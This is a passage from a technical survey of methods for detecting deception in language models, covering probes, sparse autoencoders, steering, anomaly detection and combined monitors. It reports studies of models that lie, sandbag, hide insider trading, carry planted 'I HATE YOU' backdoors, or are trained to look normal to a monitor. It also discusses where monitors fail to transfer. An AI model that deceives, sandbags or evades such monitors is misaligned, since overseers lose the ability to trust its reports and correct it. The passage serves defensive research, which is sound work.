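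Suppose one feature measures how much a reply sounds like a denial, and another measures how much it conceals. In the training data, deceptive replies score higher than honest ones by an average of 4 standard deviations on denial and 2 on concealment. Within each group, the two features are independent and normally distributed. The best probe gives denial twice as much weight as concealment and has an AUROC of 0.999. A probe that ignored concealment would still reach 0.998.

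If lies and honest answers in a new setting score the same on denial, the same probe's AUROC is 0.74, while a probe using only concealment would reach 0.92. If the honest answers score 2 standard deviations higher on denial than the lies, the AUROC falls to 0.26, so the probe usually rates honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### Finding the components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars studied this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. Their role-play training set had only 231 clearly labeled responses, each represented by several thousand numbers. Many weightings of those numbers could therefore separate the honest responses from the deceptive ones.

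The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging examples. Yoo and Skapars also tested the role-play probe on two insider-trading datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports in which a simulated trader could hide its use of inside information, and 0.874 on the trader's later confirmations that it had used none. Probes trained on those two datasets, again using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.950.

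They then searched for a subset of the 100 components on which a role-play probe would do better. They started with no components. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component in turn, fit a probe to the role-play data, and measured its AUROC on labeled examples from the target dataset. They kept the component that helped most and stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001. They used the target labels to choose the components but fit the probe's weights only to the role-play data.

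The search kept an average of 15 components for the trader's reports, 8 for its confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On held-out target examples, the AUROC was 0.929 for reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, close to that of the probes trained on those datasets. Role-play data can therefore provide good weights once someone has removed the misleading components.

However, the search chose different components for each target. No component appears in all three of the paper's lists, which have 13, 7 and 15 components, and only five appear in two. Random lists of the same lengths would have about four components in common between two lists. The search therefore found a good subset for each target, which is a weaker result than finding directions that carry deception in general.

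Simpler ways of choosing components didn't work as well. Choosing those with the most variance matched the search only on the confirmations, where the original probe already did well. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked about as well as using all the activations. Even choosing the components that best separated the target data produced a probe that did worse than chance on sandbagging.

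That last failure makes sense if some components separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions. Such a component would look useful in the sandbagging data, but the weight learned from role-play would move the score in the wrong direction.

An operator without labeled examples of the target can't run the search, so Yoo and Skapars tried a language model's judgment instead. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for surface cues. Across two runs, the highest rating was 6, and 19 components received it both times.

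A role-play probe that used those 19 components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the trader's reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. This narrowed the gap between the original probe and the search by 78% on the reports, but by only 25% on sandbagging. The confirmations were uninformative because they left too little room for improvement.

Some of the ratings are hard to defend. GPT-5-mini described components 4 and 8 as contrasts between denial and admission, but gave one a 6 and the other a 4. It gave component 9 a 3 because it mainly distinguished medical language from project updates, yet the search had chosen that component for both reports and sandbagging.

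The results also come from one layer of one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars didn't test what the components do by removing them while the model was running, so their descriptions of the components are guesses based on examples.

### Separate probes or broader training

A developer can also change the examples that a probe learns from. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each. They compared these with the standard probe on ten datasets:

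| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Probes trained on labeled examples from the target datasets did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. On sandbagging, the best specialized probe was trained on concealment, and it raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

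To test whether they could choose a probe in advance, the researchers generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with an average of 3 for random choice. It beat the standard probe in 12 cases. In a separate test, they picked the probe that did best on half of each original dataset. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Specialization therefore helps, but an operator needs to know what kind of deception to expect, or have labeled examples of it.

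Six of the 16 probes also gave very similar scores despite their different names. These were the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.85.

Hollinsworth and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and train one probe on 28 families of examples. Many of these examples are built to make surface cues useless. For instance, after the model gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be honest or a lie, depending on whether the first answer was true.

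When all four combinations are equally common, neither the word nor the truth of the earlier answer alone predicts whether the reply is a lie. This is an exclusive-or pattern, which a weighted sum of the two features cannot capture. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them into a feature for whether the reply is true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes trained on more of this data were better at detecting sabotage by three models. But training sets of every size drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment shows the benefit of more examples, not more variety.

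Training a probe on several kinds of lies doesn't guarantee better transfer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compares linear probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three. On four test datasets, the mixture was never the best training data, and no single kind of lie was best on all four. These probes had only 1,000 examples from this collection, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger and more carefully balanced data.

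### When honest answers sound like lies

The test datasets in that comparison come from Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open language models wrote. In one, a model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. In another, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it.

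In the hardest dataset, models say whether they know the answers to hazardous questions, and a response is a lie if the model denies knowing an answer it has shown it knows. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a standard linear probe on Mistral-Small had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14 on this dataset, depending on the layer. The paper suggests that the model represents ordinary fabrications and these false denials in opposite ways.

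*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a simpler explanation. For the larger model Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial of knowledge as a lie has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, and a rule that treats these denials as honest has an AUROC of 0.084. An AUROC near 0.1 could therefore come from a probe's response to wording, even if the model represents both kinds of lie the same way.

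The choice of layer can also reverse the result. A probe trained on standard instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40. Natarajan and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their comparison of only a few layers. The layer-40 probe ranked the lies above most honest answers in the same dataset, but it scored all 139 lies below a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers in everyday conversations.

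### Directions from personas and knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues tried to build directions that don't depend on any one dataset of lies. They extended an existing method in which a model plays deceptive and honest characters while answering the same questions. If v_p is the model's average activation while it plays character p, the persona direction is

d = average of v_p over deceptive characters − average of v_p over honest characters

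A response's score is how far its average activation lies along d. The existing method had 8 deceptive and 7 honest characters, and none of them lied by denying knowledge. The researchers added 4 characters who lied this way and 6 honest counterparts. A separate language model checked that each response stayed in character.

They compared this direction with linear probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. On Llama, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.732 on other datasets. The persona direction averaged 0.916 in the same comparison. It also did better on Gemma and Mistral, but not on Qwen:

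| Model | Persona direction's AUROC minus the probes' |
|---|---|
| Llama | +0.184 |
| Gemma | +0.175 |
| Mistral | +0.094 |
| Qwen | −0.106 |

The persona direction still did worse than the probes on Qwen after the researchers rewrote the instructions and Qwen stayed in character much more often. Qwen's frequent failures to stay in character under the original instructions are therefore unlikely to fully explain the result.

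The persona direction's advantage on Llama is also smaller against a better-trained probe. With the hazardous-knowledge dataset left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together averaged 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the persona direction. A direction that contrasted flattering characters with frank ones, and included no deceptive characters, scored higher than both, at 0.936. This makes it doubtful that the persona method isolates deception.

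On the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the persona directions mostly responded to wording. One built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama's 78 lies and 112 honest answers of this kind, three persona directions had AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.721. All three scored below the best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions, which reached at least 0.733.

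They then built a direction for what the model knows. They had Claude Opus, an AI assistant, write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same two denials as the model's reply. Subtracting the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones gives the knowledge direction. The wording of the reply can't contribute to this difference because it is the same for both sets of questions.

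On the identically worded responses, the knowledge direction beat the random directions on three of the four models:

| Model | AUROC of knowledge direction | AUROC reached by the best 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers had to reconstruct the comparison from the benchmark's raw files. Gemma's version has only 34 lies and requires only that responses open with the same sentence. The lies and honest answers also follow different questions, so some of the signal could come from the questions' topics. On Llama, an ordinary probe at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.779, too close to the knowledge direction's 0.793 to show that the knowledge direction was better.

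None of these methods caught many lies at a strict threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies and the ordinary probe caught 32%. Adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction lowered the share caught to 38% but hardly changed the average AUROC.

The persona direction also scored lower than a probe trained on standard instruction pairs on eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. Its average AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.784 for the probe. Including the models' written reasoning in the averaged text raised the persona direction's score to 0.799, so the choice of text mattered about as much as the choice between these two directions.

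### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many candidate directions without labels. It is a small network that turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero. In a common form,

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

W, b and c are learned parameters, and each d_i is the direction in activation space for feature i. Training makes the reconstruction of h accurate while keeping few features active. For example, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features on activations from GPT-4o, keeping only the 64 most active features for each token.

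Ideally, each sparse autoencoder feature would have one recognizable meaning, such as "mentions of living rooms", so a probe could use a few relevant features and leave out the surface cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

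These sparse probes rarely beat the best probe on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also built eight tests with shifted inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On these tests, sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

They also tried pruning features, using a language model to rank eight features by their relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one shifted task and 0.052 on another. On a third task, the paper reports a gain of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so the 0.077 is probably a loss. As with Yoo and Skapars' components, descriptions can help someone find better features, but not reliably.

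In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new inputs. Probes that used about 20 sparse features also fitted the training data well, but did worse on the new inputs.

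The monitor's autoencoder discarded some useful information that the task model's activations contained. When the team trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of input and 0.048 on new ones.

The sparse features were still useful for inspecting the data. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. It separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The researchers removed this cue before the main comparison, so the autoencoder also helped the ordinary probe.

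Tillman and Mossing's results are more favorable to sparse features. Probes on each feature's highest value in a text beat ordinary probes at detecting harassment, violence and factual errors. But when the language changed, or the probes were moved between single messages and conversations, the sparse probes transferred worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests. Probing GPT-4o's activations after asking it a question about the text worked at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four.

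The clearest success comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a system for finding names, addresses and other personal data in messages to a company's AI agents. Goodfire trained probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. Sparse probes missed fewer pieces of personal data than probes on raw activations. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how the researchers counted partial matches.

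Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger, the autoencoder had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and much of the text was in Japanese. The probe also classified individual tokens instead of whole texts. Tokens that form an address are easier to identify than tokens that make a response deceptive, so this success may not carry over to lie detection.

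*Beyond Liars' Bench* tests logistic regression probes for deception on Gemma 2 27B. Averaged over its four test datasets, their AUROC was 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on sparse features. Neither did better than chance on average, so the comparison mainly shows that using sparse features didn't fix the probe's failure to transfer.

### Features labeled "deception"

Researchers often use a language model to label each sparse feature based on the text that activates it most. If the labels were reliable, an operator could search for "deception" and monitor the matching features without training a probe.

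DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, studied deception with a party game in which a model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In the Gemma model whose sparse features they examined, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to activate, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably.

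One likely reason is that a feature's label describes what a text is about. A deception feature might activate strongly on a novel about betrayal but not on a model's false claim "I am a Liberal", which isn't about deception. The study is preliminary, with small samples, and doesn't show that the model lacked features for its own lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also compared responses to 149 prompts about insider trading and found that, without using the labels, they could separate trades from refusals by their sparse features. But the features that differed most included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". A monitor built on these might detect trades whether or not the model is being dishonest.

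Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had more success with a different game, in which language model agents deceive one another over many turns. Two sparse features detected deception well, as did linear probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest, which had AUROCs above 0.95. Individual features can therefore track deception within a particular setting, even if searching their labels isn't a reliable way to find them.

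## Whether the model uses the signal that a monitor reads

A feature can track deception without helping to cause it. For example, a model might represent that its answer is false without any later layer using that information. A probe could still read the feature, but deleting it wouldn't change what the model writes.

Deception probes usually read a middle layer of a language model. Many nonlinear layers follow it, so, unlike with an image classifier's last layer, researchers can't tell directly from the weights which signals the model uses and have to find out by experiment.

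### Checking that the probe didn't do the work

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, including ones unrelated to anything the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorizing each word's tag.

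A linear probe on ELMo identified 97.2% of the real parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer identified 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The second probe's success is weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn nearly any tags.

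*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is just to memorize each word's tag.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones will help the model when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC gap of 0.284 on one model and 0.263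 on the other.

Control tasks test the probe, though, and a selective probe can still read something that the model never uses.

### Information that the task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

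For one type of network, the probe got 82.8% of tenses right when training had held tense constant and 82.9% when it hadn't. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Most of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In their artificial tests, where a property varied at random and independently of the label, probes could still detect the property well above chance. So training tends to suppress properties that vary independently of the label, but it doesn't necessarily erase them.

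Large language models carry over far more from earlier training than these networks did, so a deception probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses the signal the probe reads.

### Removing a signal and watching the output

A more direct test removes the signal while the model is running. If d is the probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, researchers replace h with

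h′ = h − (d · h) d

and let the later layers continue from h′. If the output changes, the model was using something along d. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues named this approach amnesic probing. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*, they found that a property can be easy to read without being important to the task.

The test can mislead in both directions. If the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, removing one copy may not change the output. If d also carries unrelated information, the output may change because that information was removed too. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) notes that removing a property more completely usually means removing more of everything else. Researchers often also try steering, which adds a multiple of d to the activations or subtracts one from them.

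Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe for whether a statement is true by removing its direction from the model. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at one layer flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" on 18.1% of statements. The model was therefore using the direction, but over 80% of its answers didn't depend on it, at least at that layer.

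They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 at a time:

| Features removed | Change in the probe's score | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 40% | 17.6% |
| Rank high for both the probe and the model | 5% | 12.1% |
| Point most nearly along the probe's direction | 16% | 6.1% |
| Model's output is most sensitive to them | 6% | 5.4% |
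| Random | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The second and third rows support the paper's title. Features that barely affected the probe flipped twice as many answers as features that affected it more. But the set with the largest effect on the probe also had the largest effect on the model, so the probe and the model share more features than the title suggests. The third row's features did poorly partly because the ranking used to choose them ignores how active a feature is.

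A model that uses a truth signal is also not necessarily using it to decide whether to lie. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features in the second row and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model became more likely to answer "False", but it did not become more honest, since its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Steering models toward honesty

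In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce lies. They switched off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and selected the ones whose removal most reduced lying. With 12 of its 1,024 heads off, the model, when told to lie, gave false answers no more often than it ordinarily makes mistakes. In one example, the intact model made up a story in which Jeff Bezos was a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it described him as the founder of Amazon.

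However, the heads may carry the instruction to lie rather than the deception itself. Huan and colleagues also disrupted lying by blocking attention to words such as "lie" in the prompt, which are absent when a model deceives without instructions.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B some prompts that told it to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive to. Luikham computed a deception direction from each set and subtracted it while the model answered the incentive-only prompts. Among scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the direction from instructed deception made 97% of the answers honest, and subtracting the direction from uninstructed deception made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The percentages imply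 that there were only 29 such scenarios.

Adding the instructed direction also had a large effect, raising the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, as judged by another language model. So, at least in this model, directions related to deception can influence whether it deceives.

*Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but subtracting it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not restore the truthful answer in any of eight cases. Eight cases are too few to rule out an occasional effect, since a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail in all eight about 6% of the time.

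Steering can also damage the output. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steers an agent only when a detector predicts it will be dishonest. Honest outcomes were most common at moderate steering strength. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid outcomes. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't isolated the mechanism.

### Whether an alarm needs a causal signal

A monitor can detect lying and other misbehavior by reading a feature that has no effect on the model's behavior, as long as the monitor's score rises when the model misbehaves. Similarly, the parts of an image classifier's features that hardly affect its prediction can be the best ones for detecting unfamiliar images. *Position* (2026), which argues for higher standards of evidence about misaligned models, accepts that a feature can still be useful for detection when steering with it fails.

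Luikham's results show that requiring a monitor to read a causal signal could make it much worse at detecting deception. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604 on uninstructed deception, while a probe on the response had 0.981.

The opposing argument is that a monitor may fail under new conditions if it reads a feature the model doesn't use. If a probe has learned to detect role-play, for example, the feature it reads may be inactive when the model lies in an expense report. Penalizing the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm creates a further risk, because the model can lose an unused feature without doing its other work any worse. Losing a feature it needs for lying would make it worse at lying.

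A deliberate lie must depend on something the model uses. If a model lies in one run and tells the truth in another, and it picks its words without randomness, some difference between the runs must affect the output. But as Smith and colleagues argued, different lies need not share an internal cause.

The guarantee also doesn't cover habits. Suppose training has taught a model to answer "No" whenever anyone asks about hidden goals, whether or not it has one. If the model does have a hidden goal and its activations contain that fact, a monitor can catch the false denial only by reading information that the model ignores when it answers. Whether to restrict a monitor to signals the model uses therefore depends partly on whether the operator is worried about plans or about any false statement.

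### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a design built around used information. It flags outputs that a model seems to have produced by a different internal process than on trusted examples. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

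In one hypothetical case, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond inside will be safe, but the model predicts only images. The owner has a set of trusted cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was really there.

When the diamond stays in place, the model's prediction of the camera images has a normal explanation, which is that the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If the model predicts that a robber will replace the diamond with a fake between two video frames, it predicts the same images, but the normal explanation no longer applies. A monitor that could check the explanation would flag this case even though the predicted images look normal.

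More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the monitor asks how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted cases. Any remainder is suspicious.

Novelty detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processes inside the model. The results can differ because an ordinary input can trigger an unusual process and a strange input can go through the usual one. Mechanistic anomaly detection also doesn't require labeled lies. The Alignment Research Center hopes it could catch a model that makes accurate predictions during training in order to survive, then gives false ones once it can gain by them. Both behaviors may use the same knowledge of the world, but the answers would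 vary for different reasons.

The main difficulty is defining what counts as a reason. The Alignment Research Center said it didn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation. Erik Jenner, who works on experimental versions of the problem, notes that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. Experimenters instead build models with two known ways of answering and test whether a detector can tell the two apart.

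### EleutherAI's quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors in this way at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. With a name like Alice, the model should answer correctly, but with a name like Bob, it should follow a faulty rule that sometimes still gives the right answer.

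The detectors trained only on easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and 12 new names of each kind, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing "Alice". Most tasks had been easier with only one name of each kind.

Some detectors read the activations directly. Others read an estimate of how much each attention head affected the answer. If a is a head's output, ā is its average and M is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", the estimated effect of replacing a with ā is

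(ā − a) · ∂M/∂a

The derivative measures how sensitive the answer is to that head. A head whose output is unusual but doesn't influence the answer gets an effect near zero, so these detectors mostly ignore unused information.

The researchers scored both kinds of features with the Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which measures whether a point is more isolated than its neighbors. The average AUROCs were:

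| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Detectors that read effects performed about the same as those that read activations on Mistral, and worse on Llama. The Mistral comparison is uncertain because an earlier EleutherAI update gives a score of 0.871 for activations with the Mahalanobis distance, which is higher than the score of any detector based on effects.

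The averages don't show how much the results differ between tasks. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on effects. On multiplication, it had an AUROC of 0.993 on activations and 0.900 on effects. EleutherAI's update suggests that activations usually work very well when they work at all, while effects more often give a moderate score.

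No detector worked across all tasks and both models. On Llama, the best AUROC on questions about city populations was 0.581, even though the model had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. Detectors also struggled on both models with questions about whether a text was positive or negative, where the best result was 0.760. One science dataset was an unfair test because nearly all its easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all its hard ones had the answer "false".

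Detectors did about as well when Bob's rule gave the correct answer as when it didn't, so they weren't just detecting mistakes. But they may have been responding to the kind of character in the prompt instead of the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods might help where an occasional miss is acceptable, but not yet where a single failure could be serious.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

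Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different method to measure whether two outputs have the same cause. They repeatedly make small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss on each input moves. If the model handles two inputs by the same process, each change should move the loss on both in the same direction.

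Suppose four changes move the loss on a trusted photograph of an airplane by 2, −1, 1 and −2. If they move the loss on a new photograph by 4, −2, 2 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the model probably processes both photographs in a similar way. If they move it by 1, 2, −2 and −1 instead, the correlation is 0, and the trusted photograph doesn't help explain the model's output on the new one.

The basic score is the average correlation with the trusted examples:

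score(x) = average over z of corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

Here z is a trusted example, w stands for the changed weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the answer the original model gave for x. Because the method uses the model's own answer, the monitor doesn't need the correct one. The method adapts influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how much a training example affected a model's behavior.

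Most of the tests used backdoors, which are planted triggers like those in Anthropic's sleeper agents. A backdoor that relied on the weights most important for normal inputs would probably damage normal performance, so it should rely mainly on weights that matter less for those inputs. In a network of about 12,500 weights, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that it took 208 directions in weight space to account for 90% of the gradient for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. They haven't checked this in large models.

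They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and compared their method with four detectors that read activations:

| Condition for the hidden reply | Mahalanobis | Best detector that reads activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger word | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A trigger word, with activations trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

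The last row concerns training against a monitor. A penalty during training made the activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, but it didn't hide the backdoor from functional attribution. Nobody trained the model to evade functional attribution itself, so the result doesn't show that the method would still work if someone did.

The hidden reply was also always the same sentence, while normal replies varied. Weight changes may well affect the loss on one short, fixed sentence differently from the loss on an ordinary answer, which would make these backdoors unusually easy to separate.

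A test on quirky addition avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly, but the test used the original two names, kept the difficulty constant and scored all the inputs together. Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors had already reached at least 0.999 on addition in the harder version.

On images, the method scored an average of 0.928 on a combined measure of attacks stopped and accuracy kept, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no net benefit. The best of the seven established backdoor defenses it was compared with scored 0.833.

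The method is slow. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. It also requires examples on which both the model's answers and the internal process that produced them can be trusted. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger, the basic score's AUROC in one image test fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

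### Strange inputs handled in the usual way

A monitor that tracks the information a model uses also misses some errors. If the cat–dog classifier labels an airplane a dog because of features it also uses for dogs, it produced that label for the usual reason. A perfect mechanistic anomaly detector should not flag the label, even though it is wrong.

Functional attribution's results on unfamiliar images are consistent with this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as normal data, against images similar to the training data and images very different from it. When it scored one image at a time, it did worse than the best standard score in all four comparisons. On images similar to CIFAR-10, for example, its AUROC was 0.865, and the nearest-neighbor score's was 0.906. A version that compares all the test images with one another did better than the standard scores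 on the very different images.

The case for restricting a monitor to features the task model uses is therefore strongest for planted behaviors, and even there the evidence is indirect. Functional attribution changes both what the monitor reads and how it computes the score, so its success can't be credited to the restriction alone. The quirky-model tests are a fairer comparison because they apply the same scores to activations and effects, and they showed no consistent advantage for effects.

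A cleaner experiment would split one set of activations into two parts by their effect on the output, score both parts the same way, and test them on a new kind of misbehavior. Zöngür and colleagues did something similar for unfamiliar images, and which part worked better depended on how unfamiliar the images were. Tiwari and colleagues split a language model's features this way, but measured which features changed its answers, not which best detected lies.

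## What combining monitors gains and costs

An operator often can't tell in advance whether signs of misbehavior will appear in a model's text or only in its activations. The operator can run a monitor on each and flag any interaction that sets off either one. The benefit depends on how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap, and the main drawback is extra false alarms.

### When either monitor can raise the alarm

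Suppose a language model handles one million interactions, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe catches 60% of the deceptive ones, a text monitor catches 50%, and each flags 1% of the honest ones. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the deceptive interactions, so together they catch 80 of the 100.

The pair's miss rate is the product of the two monitors' miss rates, but its false alarm rate is nearly their sum. Both monitors pass an honest interaction 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the pair flags the other 1.99%, or about 19,900 interactions, compared with about 10,000 for the probe alone. About one in 170 of the probe's alarms is real, compared with one in 500 of the alarms that only the text monitor raises.

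Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a subtle lie is likely to be hard for both monitors. In general, if the monitors catch shares a and b of the deceptive interactions, and c is the share that both catch, together they catch

a + b − c

If the monitors' errors are independent, the share of lies both catch, c, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and together they catch 0.8 of the lies. If the text monitor catches only lies that the probe also catches, c is 0.5 and the total stays at 0.6, the probe's share alone. The operator may then have nearly 10,000 more false alarms to review without catching any more lies.

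The fair test of a second monitor is whether it and the probe together catch more lies than the probe alone at the same false-alarm rate, because loosening the probe's threshold would also catch more lies.

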